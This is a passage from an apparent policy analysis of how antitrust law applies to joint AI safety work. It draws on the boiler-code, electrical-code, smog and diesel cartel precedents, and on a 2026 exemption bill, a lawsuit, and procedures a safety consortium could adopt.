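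AI developers make a similar argument to the engineers' when they say they need to coordinate because racing makes them careless. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the engineers' case and warns that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, companies will soon use other social goals as excuses too. A common safety test is easier to defend because it lets buyers compare models, which gives developers a reason to compete on safety.

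### The cooperative research statutes

A company that wins an antitrust suit in the United States normally collects three times its losses. By the early 1980s, many in Congress feared that this was deterring American companies from doing research together while Japanese competitors gained ground. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research ventures case by case under the rule of reason, taking into account their effects on competition in research. It also limits a venture's liability to actual damages if the venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing its agreement. The government then publishes the members' names and the venture's aims in the Federal Register.

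Suppose a joint project is worth $20 million to its members but carries a 5% risk of losing a lawsuit over $200 million of harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is $30 million. Registering the project limits liability to single damages and lowers the expected cost to $10 million, so the project is worthwhile only if the members register it. They can still lose the lawsuit, because registration reduces the damages without changing what is legal.

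Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to standards development organisations in 2004. The 2004 extension also covers an organisation's checks on whether products comply. To qualify, the organisation must follow procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The reduced damages protect the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. If SAFA qualified, and its members used it to shut out a rival such as Cohere, SAFA might owe single damages while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic owed triple.

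The Act's protection for research ventures doesn't cover exchanges of price or cost information that the research doesn't require, and it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members may research on their own. Members can therefore build a test together under the Act, but it generally doesn't protect an agreement to stop looking for better tests.

MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, has filed notices under the Act since 2020. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that notification will generally be unavailable for AI security work because the research moves too fast for formal contracts. This reasoning is fair for two security teams sharing information during an attack, but less convincing for a body like SAFA, which would need a charter and a budget anyway.

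The equivalent EU law is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standardisation agreement will normally not restrict competition if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that fails any of these conditions may still be lawful, but the companies then have to assess its actual effects. SAFA would fall outside this safe harbour if it made compliance a condition of membership.

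### Exclusion: the boiler code and the electrical code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a private body, but by the 1970s most American states had written its boiler safety code into law. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that cut off the fuel after a short delay.

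A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He helped draft a letter asking ASME about cut-offs with a delay. The subcommittee's chairman, who had helped plan the letter, then wrote the reply, warning that with a delay, nobody could be sure the water would stay above a dangerous level. ASME sent the reply on its stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

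In ASME v. Hydrolevel (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The two men had acted with ASME's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to stop its officials from misusing its reputation. An informal answer from an AI consortium can likewise do as much damage as a formal rule. If SAFA's staff told one large customer that a rival's safeguards "raised questions" under the standard, the rival could lose the sale without failing a test.

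Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) arose from a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 the association's members were due to decide whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, feared the competition, so it and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits what to do. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

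Allied hadn't broken the association's rules, and it argued that because governments adopted the code, trying to influence it was political petitioning, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because, although companies may jointly lobby a legislature, the association was a private body whose voters included people with an economic interest in the result. Following a consortium's rules is therefore no defence if one firm can use them to decide the question for commercial reasons.

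In both cases, the plaintiffs objected to how the committee or the meeting had reached its decision, so the court did not have to find that the excluded product was safe. This makes exclusion easier to prove, because a judge can see who wrote a test for biological risk and who voted on it without being able to evaluate the test itself.

### Leniency: smog equipment and diesel exhaust

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American car makers and their trade association over equipment to control smog. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to work on the problem together and to share patents without royalties. The complaint alleged that they had also agreed not to compete, and that no company would publicise or install a device before the others were ready. It also alleged that they had agreed to tell California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models.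 After the state approved devices from four outside manufacturers in 1964, the car makers found they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls and required them to license patents to others without royalties. Sharing patents could have spread good equipment faster, but the government alleged that it removed any advantage in being first, and that the companies then used the joint programme to prevent any of them from going first.

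The European Commission had stronger evidence in 2021, because the car makers confessed. Daimler, BMW and three companies in the Volkswagen group sold diesel cars that injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each company then knew the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so.

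The Commission found that this was a cartel and fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Gomez uses the same word for SAFA's conveners. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. The agreement would have been illegal even if every car had met the legal limit, because the companies had agreed not to do better than the law required.

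The Commission had no concerns about other parts of the cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the liquid and joint work on dosing software. The same companies had therefore discussed one technology both lawfully and unlawfully. A meeting on how to measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks could likewise drift into discussing how much resistance customers should expect.

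Competition law offers less protection against lenient standards than these cases suggest. Hydrolevel and Indian Head had a strong reason to sue because they had lost sales. People who breathed dirty air each had much less at stake and couldn't see the meetings, so governments brought the smog and diesel cases. And if SAFA's members wrote a weak test but remained free to exceed its requirements, their agreement might not be unlawful.

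### From sharing warnings to delaying releases

Some forms of cooperation between AI developers could carry much more legal risk than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats from coordinating on capabilities, release dates and the pace of development, which are closer to what companies compete on.

| Joint activity | Closest precedent | Likely treatment in the United States |
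|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak or a report of an attack | A 2014 government statement on sharing cyber threats | Low risk if prices and product plans stay out of it |
| Agreeing on how to test a model | Hydrolevel and Allied Tube | Rule of reason; the risk depends on who decides and how |
| Agreeing to delay a release or limit training | The smog and diesel cases | High risk; a court may find it illegal per se |

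The threshold in a standard can move an agreement from the second row to the third. Suppose SAFA publishes a test of hacking skill and describes a score above 80% as dangerous. The members have agreed only on a measurement if each developer decides for itself what to do about a high score, but they have agreed to restrict output if they promise one another not to release any model that scores above 80%. Holland & Knight describe Amodei's coordination proposal in similar terms, with checkpoints that a model would have to pass before further development. A promise to add a specified safeguard would probably be easier to defend than a promise to delay release, because customers could still buy the model.

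The car makers in the smog case were accused of delaying equipment that made their products safer, while AI developers who agreed to a slowdown would be delaying products that might be dangerous. But a court looking for a restriction on output would find much the same form in both agreements, and a delayed model might also have better safeguards than the one customers are already using. The aim of avoiding danger is a good reason for Congress to permit a slowdown, but it is less useful as a defence if Congress hasn't done so.

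### What the companies and the government said in 2026

In a September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Business Standard's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026). Three days later Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant common tests and Amodei also meant the pace of development. Lehane's statement does not help a company that wants to agree on release dates with its competitors.

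Regulators were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large developers from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law didn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration, so no exemption was needed.

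Stanley Woodward, who now runs that division, took a similar view on 17 September. He said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). He was also considering whether to update the 2014 cyber statement to cover AI. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Koenig's account suggests that at least some developers wanted more than permission to share tests.

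The companies have little official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and, as aicentral noted, hadn't issued one after the comment period closed in May. A company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which tells it whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. This often takes months, according to Just Security. That could be too slow for an urgent threat, but it would fit SAFA's timetable, and the three companies could have asked for a letter as soon as they had a draft charter.

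Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey rejected an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance or review letters instead. One cited industries' long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers don't measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally. Still, it is somewhat surprising that most of a business lobby's panel opposed an exemption for business.

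Guidance describes how the agencies will use their own discretion. Unlike an exemption, it doesn't prevent customers, competitors or state governments from suing.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill for a narrow exemption on 23 July 2026. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against "distillation", in which a foreign laboratory trains its model on an American model's answers. The sponsors intend the bill to cover work through the Frontier Model Forum and other industry consortia. Google was the only frontier developer among its 14 endorsers.

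The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than distillation. The risks it covers include chemical, biological and cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could cause those harms. It would exempt companies' good-faith exchanges of information or assistance about a covered risk. It would also exempt agreements between companies to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

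A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. This could be difficult when a safety measure also affects competition. If two developers agreed to a three-month pause after finding a real danger, and one of them was already three months behind, the pause would protect the public but also let that developer catch up. A plaintiff would look for emails that mentioned catching up, as evidence of a second purpose.

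In other respects the bill is generous. The companies would have to notify the department but wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The government publishes notices filed under the cooperative research statutes, but this notice would stay secret, so a competitor might never learn why several rivals had changed their plans at once. The information-sharing exemption specifically excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts, but the bill has no such list for agreements to delay. Those practices would probably fail the test of exclusive purpose, though a court would have to decide that. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

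The exemption covers common standards less clearly than it covers warnings or delays. Google's representative said the bill would help the industry to collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks", but the bill's text mentions neither. Exchanging test methods probably counts as sharing information for "evaluating" or "testing" a risk. The exemption may not cover an agreement that every member must use one test, or that customers should reject a model that hasn't passed it.

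The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bloomberg reported in September that the bill's text had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Companies that coordinate can't rely on an exemption until Congress enacts it.

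### The first lawsuit

Four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In Buist v. Anthropic, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would reduce the value of a subscription. They want triple damages on behalf of subscribers across the country.

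The complaint contains no internal documents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeded, executives would be punished for raising legal doubts in public, which is presumably where critics of private consortia would want such doubts raised.

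The plaintiffs' obvious difficulty is that endorsing a rival's essay isn't the same as agreeing to a particular limit. Lehane's confirmation that the companies had been working together for several weeks helps them somewhat, although he was describing safety work. No court has ruled on the claims. The injunction they want matches the distinction between measurement and output quite closely. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), it would forbid joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates, but each company could still take its own safety measures. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

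### Procedures that reduce the risk

The boiler case shows why people with a stake in the outcome should not interpret a standard. A consortium can require staff with no such stake to draft each interpretation, have a second group review it, and publish the question, the answer and the names of those involved. A company that disputes a ruling also needs somewhere to appeal. When Hydrolevel complained to ASME, the matter went back to the subcommittee that had caused the problem, by then chaired by the McDonnell & Miller vice-president.

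Open membership alone isn't enough to protect competition, because a company can recruit new members to win a vote, as Allied Tube did. A consortium can limit each company to one vote, give developers, customers and independent experts separate blocks of votes, and close the list of voters before it announces a proposal. It should also record the technical reasons for a decision, so that a losing company can dispute the evidence as well as the vote count.

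The smog and diesel cases show why a consortium should leave some decisions to its individual members. Members should remain free to run harder tests, publish the results, fix a fault before their rivals do and release a safer product early. Written agendas and a lawyer at technical meetings can help prevent discussion of launch dates and future products. Mondaq likewise advises companies to define the joint work narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and decide for themselves what to do with the results.

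These procedures have drawbacks in AI. Some test questions must stay secret, so a rejected developer may have to let an independent expert examine the evidence on its behalf. Balanced committees are also slow, as the ISO's timetable shows. But a body that skips them to keep up with new models loses some of its best evidence that it acted fairly.

A harder problem is enforcing the standard without increasing antitrust risk. Letting members ignore the standard reduces that risk, but a body whose members can ignore a failed test has the main weakness of early Responsible Care. Congress dealt with this for brokers by giving FINRA legal powers. Without a similar law, SAFA could publish each model's results and leave customers, insurers and governments to respond separately. A developer would then have a reason to hold back a failing model without having promised its rivals anything.
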